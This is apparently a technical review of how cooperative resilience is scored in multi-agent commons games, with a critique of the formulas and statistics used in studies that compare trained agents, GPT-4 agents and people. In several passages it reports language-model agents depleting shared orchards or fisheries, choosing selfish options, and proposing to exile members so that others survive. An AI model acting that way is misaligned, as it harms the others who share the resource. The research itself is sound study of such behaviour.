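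A surplus can also cancel a loss. If a group has half its normal stock for 50 steps and then a quarter more than normal for 100 steps, its score is exactly 1, the same as if nothing had happened. This cannot happen with the reserve gap that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used, so that measure seems safer for a resource that can die out.

### Where the window ends

In the 2024 method, the recovery window ends when the system should have reached a stable state, whether or not it has fully recovered, and someone has to decide when that is. The next table shows the group from the worked example with different end points for the window, assuming that the group's stock stays at 9 apples after step 250.

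| Window ends at step | 150 | 200 | 250 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $J$ | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Closing the window at step 150, when the orchard is at its worst, gives the highest score because most of the loss is still to come. After step 250, the score rises slowly towards 0.90, the level where the group settled. If a group recovered completely, its score would approach 1, so an analyst with a long enough recording could make any complete recovery look almost perfect.

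The rule in the 2026 paper gives the analyst less choice. The window runs to the end of the episode or, if another shock follows, to the last step before it. This makes scores comparable within a study, but they still depend on the length of the episode and the spacing of the shocks. With shocks at steps 50, 250 and 400, as in the 2024 experiments, the group has 200 steps to recover from the first and 150 from the second. A group that needs 180 steps would appear to recover from the first shock but not the second.

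### Finding the shock in the data

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues know when each shock happens because they schedule the shocks. Researchers who study a real fishery, or a group of agents already at work, may have only the performance curve. They can mark the start of the fall in performance by hand, but another analyst may mark a different step and get a different score.

In *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026) trained four standard machine-learning models to identify the stages of a disruption. They used 457 simulated runs of wireless networks, keeping about a fifth for testing. In each run, one to three of the network's four transmitters failed after 40 seconds and came back 20 or 40 seconds later, while the simulation recorded the chance that a data packet would arrive. The models labelled every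 moment as "plan" (normal operation), "absorb" or "recover", using only the latest 20 measurements. A filter then replaced each label with the median of the five labels around it to remove isolated errors.

The programs identified normal operation and the absorb stage almost perfectly in the networks, but were less accurate on the recover stage, where the best F1 score was 74 per cent. F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Most of the errors confused recovering with absorbing. This confusion would not change $J$ with a flat reference, because the boundary between the two stages cancels out.

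Strzoda and colleagues then applied the programs, without retraining, to 270 simulated runs of an airport in severe weather, where performance fell as aircraft queues grew. The programs detected the fall late because it was gradual. The delay affected some measures of resilience much more than others. The ratio of the area under the performance curve to the area under the reference, counted from the start of the disruption, was off by almost 10 per cent on average even with the best program. The area between the two curves, which measures the total loss, was off by less than 2 per cent.

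Suppose a program dates the shock in the worked example to step 110 instead of step 100. The stock falls only from 10 apples to 8.8 in those ten steps, so the program leaves out a stretch when performance was still high.

| | Shock dated correctly | Shock dated 10 steps late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of areas after the shock | 0.667 | 0.647 | −2.9% |
| Area lost | 500 | 494 | −1.2% |
| $J$ | 0.800 | 0.802 | +0.3% |

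$J$ barely changes, because the ten missed steps move into the calm period, where the formula counts them as 1 instead of 0.94. The same feature that makes $J$ depend on when the shock happens also makes it less sensitive to small errors in dating the shock. The error is larger if the fall is sudden. If the stock drops to 4 at once and the program detects it ten steps late, $J$ is 0.024 too high. But a shock that removes half the apples in one step is also the easiest to spot. Automatic detection is more useful when a slow over-harvester joins the group unnoticed, a case that resembles the airport more than the networks.

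These results may not carry over to the orchard. Every simulated run in the study had a single disruption followed by a return to the earlier level, so Strzoda and colleagues merged any later adaptation into the normal stage. A program trained on such runs has no examples of a group that settles permanently at a lower level, as happens when a tree dies. Some collapses also have no shock to detect, such as the one in the 2017 experiment, where no single step marks the start of the over-picking.

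### The formula in the later papers

The 2025 comparison of people and language models and the 2026 paper on learned rewards both print the profiles differently. In the notation used here, the failure profile in both papers is

$$F = \int_{t_i}^{t_f} \frac{P(t)}{R(t)}\,dt$$

and the recovery profile has the same form. Both papers then put these profiles into the same formula for the score, which multiplies them by $\Delta t_f$ and $\Delta t_r$.

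This can't be right as it stands. For a group that the shock doesn't affect, $P(t)/R(t)$ is 1 at every step. The integral of 1 over the fall is the length of the fall, so $F$ equals $\Delta t_f$ instead of 1, and the score becomes

$$\frac{t_i + \Delta t_f^{\,2} + \Delta t_r^{\,2}}{t_i + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}$$

With the times from the worked example, this is (100 + 2,500 + 10,000)/250, or 50.4. Yet according to both the 2025 paper by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues and the 2026 paper, a score of 1 means alignment with the undisturbed baseline. The units are also inconsistent, because the numerator adds a time to squares of times.

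The published scores do not fit the printed formula either. In one experiment in the 2026 paper, the shock came at step 300 of 2,000. An unaffected group would score at least 722 under the printed formula, but the averages in the paper range from 0.27 to 0.89. Measuring time as a fraction of the episode does not solve the problem, because an unaffected group would then score between 0.51 and 0.87 rather than 1, depending on when its lowest point came.

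The simplest repair is to divide each integral by the length of its period, so that each profile becomes an average over time:

$$F = \frac{1}{\Delta t_f}\int_{t_i}^{t_f} \frac{P(t)}{R(t)}\,dt \qquad G = \frac{1}{\Delta t_r}\int_{t_f}^{t_r} \frac{P(t)}{R(t)}\,dt$$

An unaffected group then has two profiles of 1 and a score of 1. The 2024 area ratios give the same result, and both papers cite the 2024 study for their method, so the printed equations probably contain an error that did not affect the calculations. But we can't tell from the equations which version the researchers computed, and the two versions can differ a lot.

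Suppose the reference is 10 apples for 90 steps, then 1 apple for 10 steps because the undisturbed group has nearly emptied its orchard. The disturbed group has 5 apples throughout. The ratio of areas is 500/910, or 0.55. The time average is 0.95, because the disturbed group has half the reference for ninety steps and five times the reference for ten. If the reference falls to zero at any step, the time average is undefined, but the ratio of areas is still defined as long as the reference is above zero at some step. The ratio of areas is therefore the better choice for an orchard where undisturbed groups often run out of apples.

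In the 2025 comparison, dividing by the shared reference before or after averaging gives the same result because the reference is constant. The order could matter for the 2026 scores, which use a reference that changes over time. With time averages, the lowest point also cancels out for every reference, constant or not, so separating failure from recovery would not affect the score.

### Successive shocks

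When an episode has several shocks, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues score each one separately and then combine the scores in pairs. If an indicator scores $a$ on one shock and $b$ on the next, the combined score is

$$\frac{a+b}{2}\,(1 + b - a)$$

The first factor is the ordinary average. The second is above 1 if the group did better on the later shock and below 1 if it did worse. Results above 1 become 1, and negative results become 0.

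Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues want to reward transformation. A system that learns from one disruption should be better prepared for the next, while one that fails to recover may become more fragile. An ordinary average would give the same score to a group that went from 0.5 to 0.8 over two shocks and a group that went from 0.8 to 0.5, although most people would expect the improving group to cope better with a third shock.

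The rule separates these two groups, scoring them 0.845 and 0.455. But it has a side effect, which is easiest to see by holding the response to the later shock at 0.8 and varying the response to the earlier one.

| Score on the earlier shock, $a$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score when $b$ = 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.845 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

A group that came through the earlier shock unharmed gets a lower combined score than a group that lost half its performance. It gets the same score as a group that failed completely. Multiplying out the formula shows how this happens:

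$$\frac{a+b}{2}\,(1+b-a) = \frac{a(1-a) + b(1+b)}{2}$$

The earlier shock enters only through $a(1-a)$, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. The derivative of the combined score with respect to $a$ is $(1-2a)/2$, so once $a$ is above 0.5, any further improvement in the earlier response lowers the combined score. As long as $a$ lies between 0 and 1, the earlier shock can change the combined score by at most 0.125. If $b$ is 1, the combined score is 1 after capping, even for a group that scored 0 on the earlier shock.

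A group that goes from 1.0 to 0.8 should not rank below one that goes from 0.5 to 0.8, even if the rule is defended as a forecast of how each group will handle the next shock. The latest response is the best evidence for such a forecast, and both groups handled the latest shock equally well. The second group's upward trend is encouraging, but the first group spared its members a heavy loss in the earlier shock. The definition of cooperative resilience also includes resisting, so a good early response should count for something.

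A smaller bonus would reward improvement without this side effect. For example, adding a quarter of the improvement to the ordinary average gives $a/4 + 3b/4$. A better early response never lowers this score. With $b$ at 0.8, raising $a$ from 0.5 to 0.8 to 1.0 raises the score from 0.725 to 0.80 to 0.85. The group that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 still scores higher (0.725) than the one that declines from 0.8 to 0.5 (0.575). Reporting the average and the change separately would be simpler still.

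With three shocks the adjustment compounds, because the 2024 study applies the formula to neighbouring pairs of scores and then repeats the process on the results until one number remains. Read this way, the procedure gives a total of 0.88 for scores of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, but 0.48 for the same scores in reverse order, although the average is 0.65 both times. The compounding makes it hard to compare episodes with different numbers of shocks. In one setting of the 2024 experiments, learning agents scored higher with three shocks than with two, which Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute to the rule's reward for improvement.

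The timing of the shocks can also produce an apparent improvement. For example, a group might face shocks at steps 50 and 250 of a 400-step episode and lose the equivalent of 30 steps each time. If the researcher counts time from the start of the episode, the earlier shock scores 0.88 and the later one 0.925, because the later one has more calm time before it. The rule counts this difference as adaptation and gives a combined score of 0.94, higher than either. If the researcher instead counts time for the later shock from when it hits, that shock scores 0.80 and the combined score drops to 0.77. Neither adjustment reflects a change in the group's behavior, since it responded to both shocks in the same way.

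Ayyub's simplified formula for repeated events instead assumes that failures are independent and that the system always returns to its previous state, so it can neither learn nor wear out. The formula would poorly describe people, who remember the last shock, or an orchard that has lost a tree. But its assumptions also keep a lucky sequence of results from being counted as evidence of learning.

### Combining the indicators

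The last step merges the indicators into one score. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which is the number of indicators divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

$$J = \frac{K}{\dfrac{1}{J_1} + \dfrac{1}{J_2} + \cdots + \dfrac{1}{J_K}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of indicators and $J_1$ to $J_K$ are their scores. The harmonic mean was chosen because each indicator stands for a separate part of the group's welfare, and a low score on one part was meant to pull down the total. Suppose a group scores 0.9 on apples, equality and satiation but only 0.2 on living trees. The ordinary mean is 0.725, which looks fairly good. The harmonic mean is 4/(1.11 + 1.11 + 1.11 + 5), or 0.48.

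The weakest indicator has by far the most influence. Raising the tree score from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the total from 0.48 to 0.60, while raising one of the other scores from 0.9 to 1.0 increases it only to 0.49. This suits the orchard, since plenty of apples now do not make up for dead trees. It also makes the total depend heavily on how the researcher defined the weakest indicator. The two definitions of satiation compared earlier gave the same delay scores of 0.5 and 0.89. With the other three indicators at 0.9, the totals would be 0.75 and 0.90.

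Adding indicators weakens the penalty for a single low score. If each agent's consumption curve counts as a separate indicator, a group of four has seven scores to combine. With six of them at 0.9 and one at 0.2, the total is 0.60 rather than 0.48, so the same failure lowers a larger group's total less.

Calm time before the shock also weakens the harmonic mean's penalty for a collapsed indicator, because it raises that indicator's own score. For example, one indicator might drop to zero at the shock and stay there while the other three score 0.95. If the shock comes at step 50 of a 1,000-step episode, the collapsed indicator scores 0.05 and the total is 0.17. If it comes at step 500, the collapsed indicator scores 0.5 and the total is 0.78.

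Finally, the score depends on whether the researcher averages over episodes before or after taking the harmonic mean. Suppose every indicator scores 1 in four of five episodes, and in the fifth the tree score is 0.1 while the other three indicators stay at 1. Scoring each episode separately and then averaging gives 0.86. Averaging each indicator first gives a tree score of 0.82 and a harmonic mean of 0.95, which hides most of the damage from the bad episode. The 2024 study averaged its curves over five episodes before scoring them, while the 2026 paper scored episodes one by one, so a given number of ruined orchards would probably lower the 2026 scores more.

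## What the score showed in learning agents, language models and people

In their 2024 study, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues first tested the score on groups of reinforcement-learning agents and, separately, on groups of agents run by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A year later they compared GPT-4 agents with people, who scored much higher. But the scores seem to be noisy, and some rise when the shocks get worse.

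### Trained agents and GPT-4 agents

Each trained agent had its own neural network and learned only from the apples it ate. Training lasted 1.28 million steps, or 769 episodes.

For the GPT-4 agents, software turned what each agent could see into a grid of characters and then into a description in words. A series of prompts then had the model store memories, make a plan, reflect on past events and choose an action. The agents took turns, each carrying out its plan before the next one moved, and a round ended when all had moved. The trained agents all moved simultaneously at each step. The researchers treated one round as ten steps, so a shock that hit the trained agents at step 250 hit the GPT-4 agents in round 25.

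The first set of experiments used apple-removal shocks, in nine conditions that combined one, two or three shocks with the three removal probabilities. The shocks came at step 250, at steps 50 and 250, or at steps 50, 250 and 400. Chacón Chamorro (2025), in *Resiliencia en sistemas multiagentes y la experiencia de un doctorado*, a talk about her doctoral research, gave the scores as numbers:

| Removal probability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
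|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agents, one shock | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Trained agents, two shocks | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Trained agents, three shocks | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 agents, one shock | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 agents, two shocks | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 agents, three shocks | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

The trained agents scored higher than the GPT-4 agents in eight of the nine conditions, averaging 0.89 against 0.54. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute this to training, during which the agents had encountered orchards with many apples and with few. The GPT-4 agents picked quickly and seemed not to understand how their picking affected regrowth. After a shock had reduced the number of trees, their picking tended to eliminate the rest.

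In the second set of experiments, the shock was a visit by the two over-harvesting bots, which entered at step 100 (or round 10).

| Length of the intrusion | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agents | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 agents | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Here the GPT-4 agents scored higher every time. The bots stayed with them for 5, 10 or 15 rounds. With the trained agents, the bots stayed for 25, 50 or 75 steps according to the 2024 preprint, but 50, 100 or 150 steps according to the slides of the 2025 talk. Both sets of figures may describe the same intrusions, since the bots moved only every other step in at least some of the runs, so 50 steps would contain 25 moves.

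So the better group depended on the shock. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues see signs of social adaptation in the GPT-4 agents. In one of the intrusions, the number of apples turned back towards the reference after the bots left, whereas the trained agents' curve kept the same slope, as if they had gone on picking as before. But the number of apples should recover somewhat once the two greedy bots leave, even if the other agents don't change their behaviour. A count of the apples each remaining agent picked before, during and after the intrusion would be better evidence of adaptation.

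The 2024 study compared each group with its own undisturbed runs, so a group that already over-picks can look resilient. The GPT-4 agents may have scored well against the bots partly because they behaved like them. The differences, between 0.05 and 0.12, are also small enough that chance could account for them.

### When worse shocks gave better scores

The score sometimes rose when shocks became more frequent or removed more apples, though one would expect it to fall. The table of apple-removal scores contains 24 pairs of neighbouring conditions that differ only in the number of shocks or only in the removal probability. The harsher condition scored higher in seven of these pairs and the same in one. For example, the trained agents scored 0.85 with two mild shocks and 0.97 with three.

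Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues take this case as a sign that the score captures the capacity to adapt, but the schedule of shocks makes that hard to believe. Runs with two shocks and runs with three are identical until step 400, so the agents could learn the same things from the first two shocks in both conditions. The trained agents' policies had also stopped changing by then. The GPT-4 agents had a memory and might have handled a third shock better because of the first two, but a higher score does not establish that they did.

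The rule for combining successive shocks could produce the same result without any learning. Suppose an indicator scores 0.80 on each of two shocks, for a combined score of 0.80. If it scores 0.95 on a third, the rule raises the combined score to 1.00, although the ordinary average is 0.85. The third score might be high just because the shock came late.

The rule can give a higher score for a worse response to the first shock, which might also explain why the trained agents scored higher after two medium shocks (0.90) than after two mild ones (0.85).

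In the strangest result in the table, GPT-4 agents facing a single shock scored 0.97 when each apple had a 0.7 chance of vanishing, but only 0.66 when the chance was 0.5. Learning cannot explain this, because there was no earlier shock to learn from, and the rule does not apply to a single shock. The most likely cause is chance, since each curve averages only five episodes. The removal probability also predicts the damage poorly. A shock always spares the last apple on a tree, so it removes few apples if the players have already picked nearly all of them. Whether they had done so by round 25 was partly luck.

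If chance can move a GPT-4 score by 0.31, it can also explain the other reversals among the GPT-4 agents, which are at most 0.22. The trained agents' reversals are at most 0.12, and chance together with the combination rule seems enough to explain them. I would therefore not treat any of the seven cases as evidence of adaptation. Running each condition fifty times instead of five, and publishing the separate score for each shock, would largely show whether the agents adapted.

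The broad trends are more believable because they are based on more runs. The GPT-4 agents averaged 0.83 with one shock, 0.40 with two and 0.38 with three. The trained agents averaged 0.94 at the lowest removal probability, 0.90 at the middle one and 0.83 at the highest. Longer bot intrusions also always lowered the score for both groups. But part of the GPT-4 agents' large drop from one shock to two may be due to timing, since the added shock came early and the formula scores early shocks lower.

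### People and GPT-4 agents

For the 2025 comparison, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues let people play the same game over a remote desktop connection. The players used a keyboard and, like the software agents, saw only the part of the orchard around them. Both people and GPT-4 agents played with and without communication. The games used the same nine combinations of apple-removal shocks, in addition to the permanent over-harvesting bot. Episodes were short, about 250 steps.

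People scored higher than the GPT-4 agents across the nine conditions, and their scores barely fell as the shocks became harsher. Without communication, the GPT-4 agents' scores dropped steeply. Human groups usually still had apples and trees at the end of an episode, while GPT-4 groups tended to finish with none. (These scores use the shared reference, so part of the lead may reflect fuller orchards.)

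People and GPT-4 agents had similar satiation and similar equality of consumption, so the GPT-4 agents seem to have eaten about as regularly as people, at least within 250 steps. But people left more apples and trees behind. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people refrained from taking the last apple on a tree and GPT-4 agents did not, which would fit both findings. They also argue that episode averages of this kind are less sensitive than the resilience score to how a group declines and recovers. That is true in principle, but in this case simple averages of the remaining apples and trees already separated people from GPT-4 agents.

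All groups played the conditions in a fixed order, from mildest to harshest, so practice increased along with severity. After each condition, the GPT-4 agents answered twenty questions about what had happened, ten standard and ten generated from the record of that episode, and kept the lessons in memory for later conditions. People's scores stayed steady, but if they got better at the game as they played, that improvement could have hidden a real effect of the harsher shocks. Randomizing the order would have avoided this problem. The GPT-4 agents' scores fell despite the practice, so they either learned little from it or learned too little to offset the harsher shocks.

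### What communication changed

People could send ten-second voice messages. Before speaking, they pressed a key to mark the message as one of six types: information, a question, their own strategy, a proposal for a common strategy, an agreement, or an evaluation of an agreement. The GPT-4 agents could send a written message of up to 50 words at every step, using the same six types.

Communication raised the human scores only modestly, perhaps because they were already high. It helped the GPT-4 agents at every level of disruption. The communicating agents kept high scores in several intermediate conditions and did poorly mainly when shocks were both frequent and severe. They also left more apples and trees than silent GPT-4 agents, though fewer than people did.

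In both populations, most messages passed on information about the surroundings, and proposals, agreements and discussions of agreements were rare. People asked more questions, while GPT-4 agents talked more about their own plans. Communication may therefore have helped the GPT-4 agents by telling them more about the orchard, such as which trees were nearly bare, rather than by letting them agree on limits. The extra text itself may also have helped, because every message went into the agents' long-term memory and gave them a fuller record to plan from. An experiment that let agents write notes to themselves without sending them could distinguish these explanations.

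Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also used a language model to convert every message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and plotted the results. The human messages formed a tight cluster, well apart from a broad cloud of GPT-4 messages. They conclude that people and language models rely on fundamentally different semantic structures, but the evidence is too weak for that because the people spoke Spanish and GPT-4 wrote English. The conversion was designed to give the same numbers to equivalent messages in different languages, but may do so imperfectly. Short remarks spoken during a game also differ from written sentences in any language.

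### A longer game for people only

In a second experiment, the orchard's apples grew back more slowly and episodes lasted 1,000 steps. The researchers ran it only with people because the GPT-4 groups had emptied the orchard in under 250 steps.

With communication, all nine scores were above 0.79. Without it, most scores were also high, but one was noticeably lower, when apples vanished three times with a probability of only 0.3. Scores rose again under harsher removal. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the participants were adapting as they moved through the conditions, which is plausible since people remember the previous game. The pattern could equally be noise, as with the odd scores of 2024. Communication raised scores most under the harsher shocks, but it did not raise them in every condition.

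The orchard lost apples and trees despite these high scores. Apples fell to about a quarter of capacity, or 16 out of 64, and living trees settled at around 60 per cent, between three and four of the original six. The permanent bot may have killed some of the missing trees. A group can still score well after losing trees if the reference runs lost trees too.

### How fair was the comparison?

The result for people is probably real, at least for this version of GPT-4 in this game, because there was such a clear difference in trees and apples at the end of the episodes. It is harder to tell how much of the result comes from better cooperation.

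People looked at a picture of the orchard, while GPT-4 received a summary in words. If an agent takes the last apple because the summary did not make clear that it was the last, the failure is one of perception rather than cooperation. People also played in real time and could speak while they moved, whereas the GPT-4 agents moved and wrote in a fixed order, and the first to write in each round could see only messages from the previous round. It is hard to say which side these differences favoured. For example, time pressure may have made people pick more slowly, which preserves trees even if nobody intends it to.

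The main text of the 2025 study does not give the number of participants. If the same few people played all nine conditions, the nine scores are not independent, and one unusually careful group could raise them all.

All the language-model scores in both studies come from GPT-4. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think its weaknesses may extend to other language-model agents that plan, reflect and use memory. This needs testing on newer models, because by the end of 2026 GPT-4 was more than three years old and far behind them. Better models might understand regrowth where GPT-4 did not, but they might also understand the individual advantage of over-picking.

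### Newer models in a failing commons

Recent studies of language models give some reason for the second worry. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently choose the selfish option in social dilemmas played only once, with or without extended reasoning. But a single game leaves no time for a resource to recover, and a player that acts selfishly in a single game may still look after an orchard it depends on.

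Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, did include a resource that can collapse. They instructed Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to be either selfish or public-spirited, and asked them to describe a strategy in words and then write it as a program. The programs then played for 20 rounds, each taking either a modest share of the stock or twice as much in every round. The stock never declined if everyone took the modest share, but it was permanently depleted after one round if everyone took the double share from a full stock.

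Public-spirited programs written by Claude and GPT kept the total payoff high in groups of every size tested, from 4 to 256. Gemini's programs did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of instructions, but in groups of 64 they reached only half of the possible range of payoffs even when all of them were public-spirited. Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copied the model and instruction of peers with higher payoffs. The population settled at 91 per cent of the possible range when the programs played in groups of four, and at 15 per cent when they played in groups of 64. Results from small orchards may therefore not apply to large populations, although the study measured total payoff and had no outside shock.

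*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studies a commons that fails for reasons beyond the group's control. Five agents fish a shared lake for up to twelve rounds. After each harvest, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and can draw on savings if it catches less. An agent that still falls short starves and leaves the game permanently. The agents can also propose laws, written as short computer programs, which take effect if a majority approves. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents, or exile a member.

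Rehm ran eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, in three versions of the lake. The five agents together need 35 units per round. In the abundant version, the lake can supply 50 indefinitely. In the second, its capacity shrinks until it can supply only 32.5, but the early surplus would be just enough to cover the shortfall. In the third, it shrinks until it can supply only 28, too little to feed all five from the catch.

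| Share of 40 runs that lasted twelve rounds with no starvation | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant lake | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking lake, just enough fish overall | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinking lake, too few fish | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to have helped when fish were plentiful, though the gain is not statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. They did not help when the lake shrank. The middle row is the most informative about resilience, because survival there was possible but required the group to save during good rounds for the bad ones. Nearly all groups failed. Similarly, in the energy-sharing experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, other recent models emptied a reserve they could have preserved.

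In the harshest lake, agents often proposed exiling members so that the rest could live, then voted the proposals down. Across all three lakes, only 1.6 per cent of the exile laws that named a victim passed. To find out why, Rehm took one law from an actual run and changed when it took effect. Only 8 per cent of votes were in favour when the ballot named an agent to be removed at once, compared with 55 per cent when it named nobody and the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Most voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had understood the law. Such agents might therefore find it easier to agree on emergency rules before an emergency, and this preparation would not show up in a performance curve until much later.

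Letting the models reason at length before acting raised the survival rate in the harshest lake from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. Giving the community a treasury of 100 units at the start, nearly three rounds' worth of food, raised it by the same amount. All eleven groups that survived with extended reasoning did so by removing members, whereas ten of the eleven that survived with a treasury kept all five members alive by passing laws that shared out the reserve.

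Neither Rehm nor Willis and colleagues report a cooperative-resilience score. In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to predict and improve the resilience of language-model teams by redesigning the prompts and the network of connections between agents, but they study teams working on assigned tasks rather than sharing a resource. How the models of 2026 would score in the orchard is therefore still unknown.

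Rehm's fishery could supply such scores, with the abundant lake as the reference, but both the indicator and the reference would need to be chosen carefully. Exiling a member raises the number of fish per head, so a score based on that number would improve when a group exiled someone. Comparing each type of group with its own results in the abundant lake would make groups with laws look slightly less resilient, only because they had more members to lose. On average, 3.98 agents survived in the abundant lake with laws and 3.12 without them, while 0.45 survived in the harshest lake in both cases. Groups with laws would therefore score 11 per cent and groups without laws 14 per cent.

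## Measures of resilience built from payoff

The quality of a resilience score based on survivors or fish per head depends on the choice of indicator. Two research teams avoid that choice by using payoff alone. One measures the fraction of its payoff that a group keeps when its surroundings change. The other measures how much a group earns starting from the position a disturbance leaves it in. The two measures can rank the same groups in opposite orders.

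### The retained fraction

In *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL*, Shraga, Azran and colleagues (2025) call a group resilient if it keeps at least a fixed share of its payoff after any unexpected change of limited size. They adapted the idea from robotics, where a team is resilient if it still performs acceptably with up to a certain number of uncooperative robots.

Let $M$ be the original environment, $M'$ a changed one, $\delta(M, M')$ the size of the change, and $U$ the group's payoff. The group is $C_K$-resilient if

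$$U(M') \geq C_K \cdot U(M) \quad \text{for every } M' \text{ with } \delta(M, M') \leq K$$

For example, if a group normally earns 200 and never earns less than 120 after a change of size 50 or smaller, it is resilient with $C_{50} = 0.6$. A larger $K$ allows larger changes, so the highest $C_K$ that a group can guarantee never rises as $K$ grows.

This worst-case form is strict. In a simulated mine, one unlucky wall might seal off all the ore and bring $C_K$ down to zero, even if every other wall is harmless. Nobody can test every possible change either. Shraga and colleagues therefore also define resilience in expectation, where the researcher draws changes at random from a chosen distribution and averages the payoffs:

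$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(M') \mid \delta(M, M') \leq K\,\big] \geq C_K \cdot U(M)$$

Suppose ten changes are equally likely. After nine of them the group keeps 90 per cent of its payoff, and after the tenth it keeps nothing. The worst-case value is 0 and the expected value is 0.81. The expected value is easier to estimate, but it makes an occasional total collapse look like a modest loss.

Some changes also reduce what anybody could earn. To allow for this, the third form divides each payoff by the best attainable payoff in the same environment, written $U_{\max}$:

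$$\frac{U(M')}{U_{\max}(M')} \geq C_K \cdot \frac{U(M)}{U_{\max}(M)}$$

If a cave-in halves the best attainable payoff from 100 to 50, and a group's payoff drops from 80 to 40, the group has kept only half of its payoff but still earns 80 per cent of the optimum, so its relative-to-optimum score is 1. This form has the same purpose as a planner's reference curve and the same drawback, which is that nobody knows the optimum in most games. The experiments used the expected form without the optimum.

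### How large is a change?

The simplest way to measure the size of a change is to count the fewest elementary changes needed to produce it. Shraga and colleagues use three kinds: changing the reward for one action in one situation, changing where one action leads, and changing the starting position. Moving a gold deposit takes two elementary changes because it removes a reward from one place and adds it in another. A wall across a dead end gets the same count as a wall across the only road, even though the wall across the road obstructs the agents more.

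For their experiments they used a finer measure, which an earlier version of the work sets out in full. Abu, Rosenschein and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Resilience in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Confusion-Based Communication*, compare the two environments one state at a time, where a state is a complete snapshot of the game. The distance between a state $s$ and its counterpart $s'$ is

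$$d(s, s') = \max_a \Big\{ \big|r(s,a) - r'(s',a)\big| + c \cdot W\big(P(s,a),\, P'(s',a)\big) \Big\}$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $c$ is a weight between 0 and 1. $W$ measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one set of probabilities into the other. The size of the change is the sum of these distances over all states.

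This makes $K$ hard to compare between games. The sum is in units of reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten would make the same wall count as a change ten times as large, although the retained fraction would stay the same. A bigger map also has more states to add up. The formula assigns size zero to a change that only moves the starting positions, because every state keeps its rewards and its possible moves. Some changes in the experiments were of this kind, including new starting positions for taxis.

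### Groups that communicate

Shraga and colleagues expected that groups whose members share information would keep more of their payoff. They tested this with reinforcement-learning agents in three games. In Cleanup, seven agents harvest apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and an agent can't harvest while cleaning. Harvest closely resembles Commons Harvest. In Multi-Taxi, two or three taxis carry passengers around a small grid. The researchers added walls, moved rivers, taxis and passengers, or removed apples and passengers, until the change reached the desired size.

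The study compared groups that did not communicate with groups that used one of four communication methods. The first three methods rely on a form of surprise, the gap between the reward an agent expected and the reward it got. In the first, agents broadcast their most surprising experiences. For example, a taxi blocked by a new wall shares that experience with the others. In the second, agents send symbols with no fixed meaning and learn to choose those that would have reduced the whole group's surprise. The third works the same way, except that each agent learns to reduce only its own surprise. In the fourth, called social influence, agents choose the messages that most affect what the others do next.

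The next table gives the average retained fraction after changes of size 200, with standard deviations in brackets. The researchers ran each experiment eight times with different random seeds.

| | Cleanup | Harvest | Multi-Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.06 (0.05) | 0.25 (0.12) | 0.27 (0.17) |
| Surprising experiences | 0.21 (0.17) | 0.38 (0.13) | 0.35 (0.13) |
| Symbols, group's surprise | 0.27 (0.08) | 0.36 (0.12) | 0.34 (0.14) |
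| Symbols, own surprise | 0.15 (0.14) | 0.33 (0.12) | 0.38 (0.15) |
| Social influence | 0.25 (0.13) | 0.36 (0.11) | 0.38 (0.13) |

When the smaller changes of size 50 and 150 are included, communicating groups kept a larger share of their payoff than silent groups in 35 of 36 comparisons and the same share in the other. The advantage was usually small for small changes. In Cleanup at size 50, for example, the silent group kept 0.62 of its payoff and the communicating group whose members reduced their own surprise kept 0.64.

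Two groups in Multi-Taxi had nearly equal payoffs before the change. The taxis that sent symbols to reduce their own surprise earned 140.15, and the silent taxis earned 141.35. After changes of size 200, the first group retained 0.38 and the second 0.27, a difference that their earlier payoffs would not have predicted.

However, the difference may be due to chance. With eight runs per group and spreads of 0.15 and 0.17, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08, so a gap of 0.11 is only 1.4 standard errors. In Cleanup, the gap between the silent group and the group that reduced collective surprise is more than six standard errors. The 36 comparisons consistently point in the same direction, which is some further evidence of a real difference. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because all four communicating groups in each comparison are compared with the same silent group.

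Shraga and colleagues give a formula for how many sampled changes guarantee an accurate average. For a spread of 0.15, the formula requires 90 samples to have a 90 per cent chance of getting within 0.05 of the true value. This is a cautious figure. If the results follow a bell curve, about 24 samples would be enough, but that is still three times as many as they ran.

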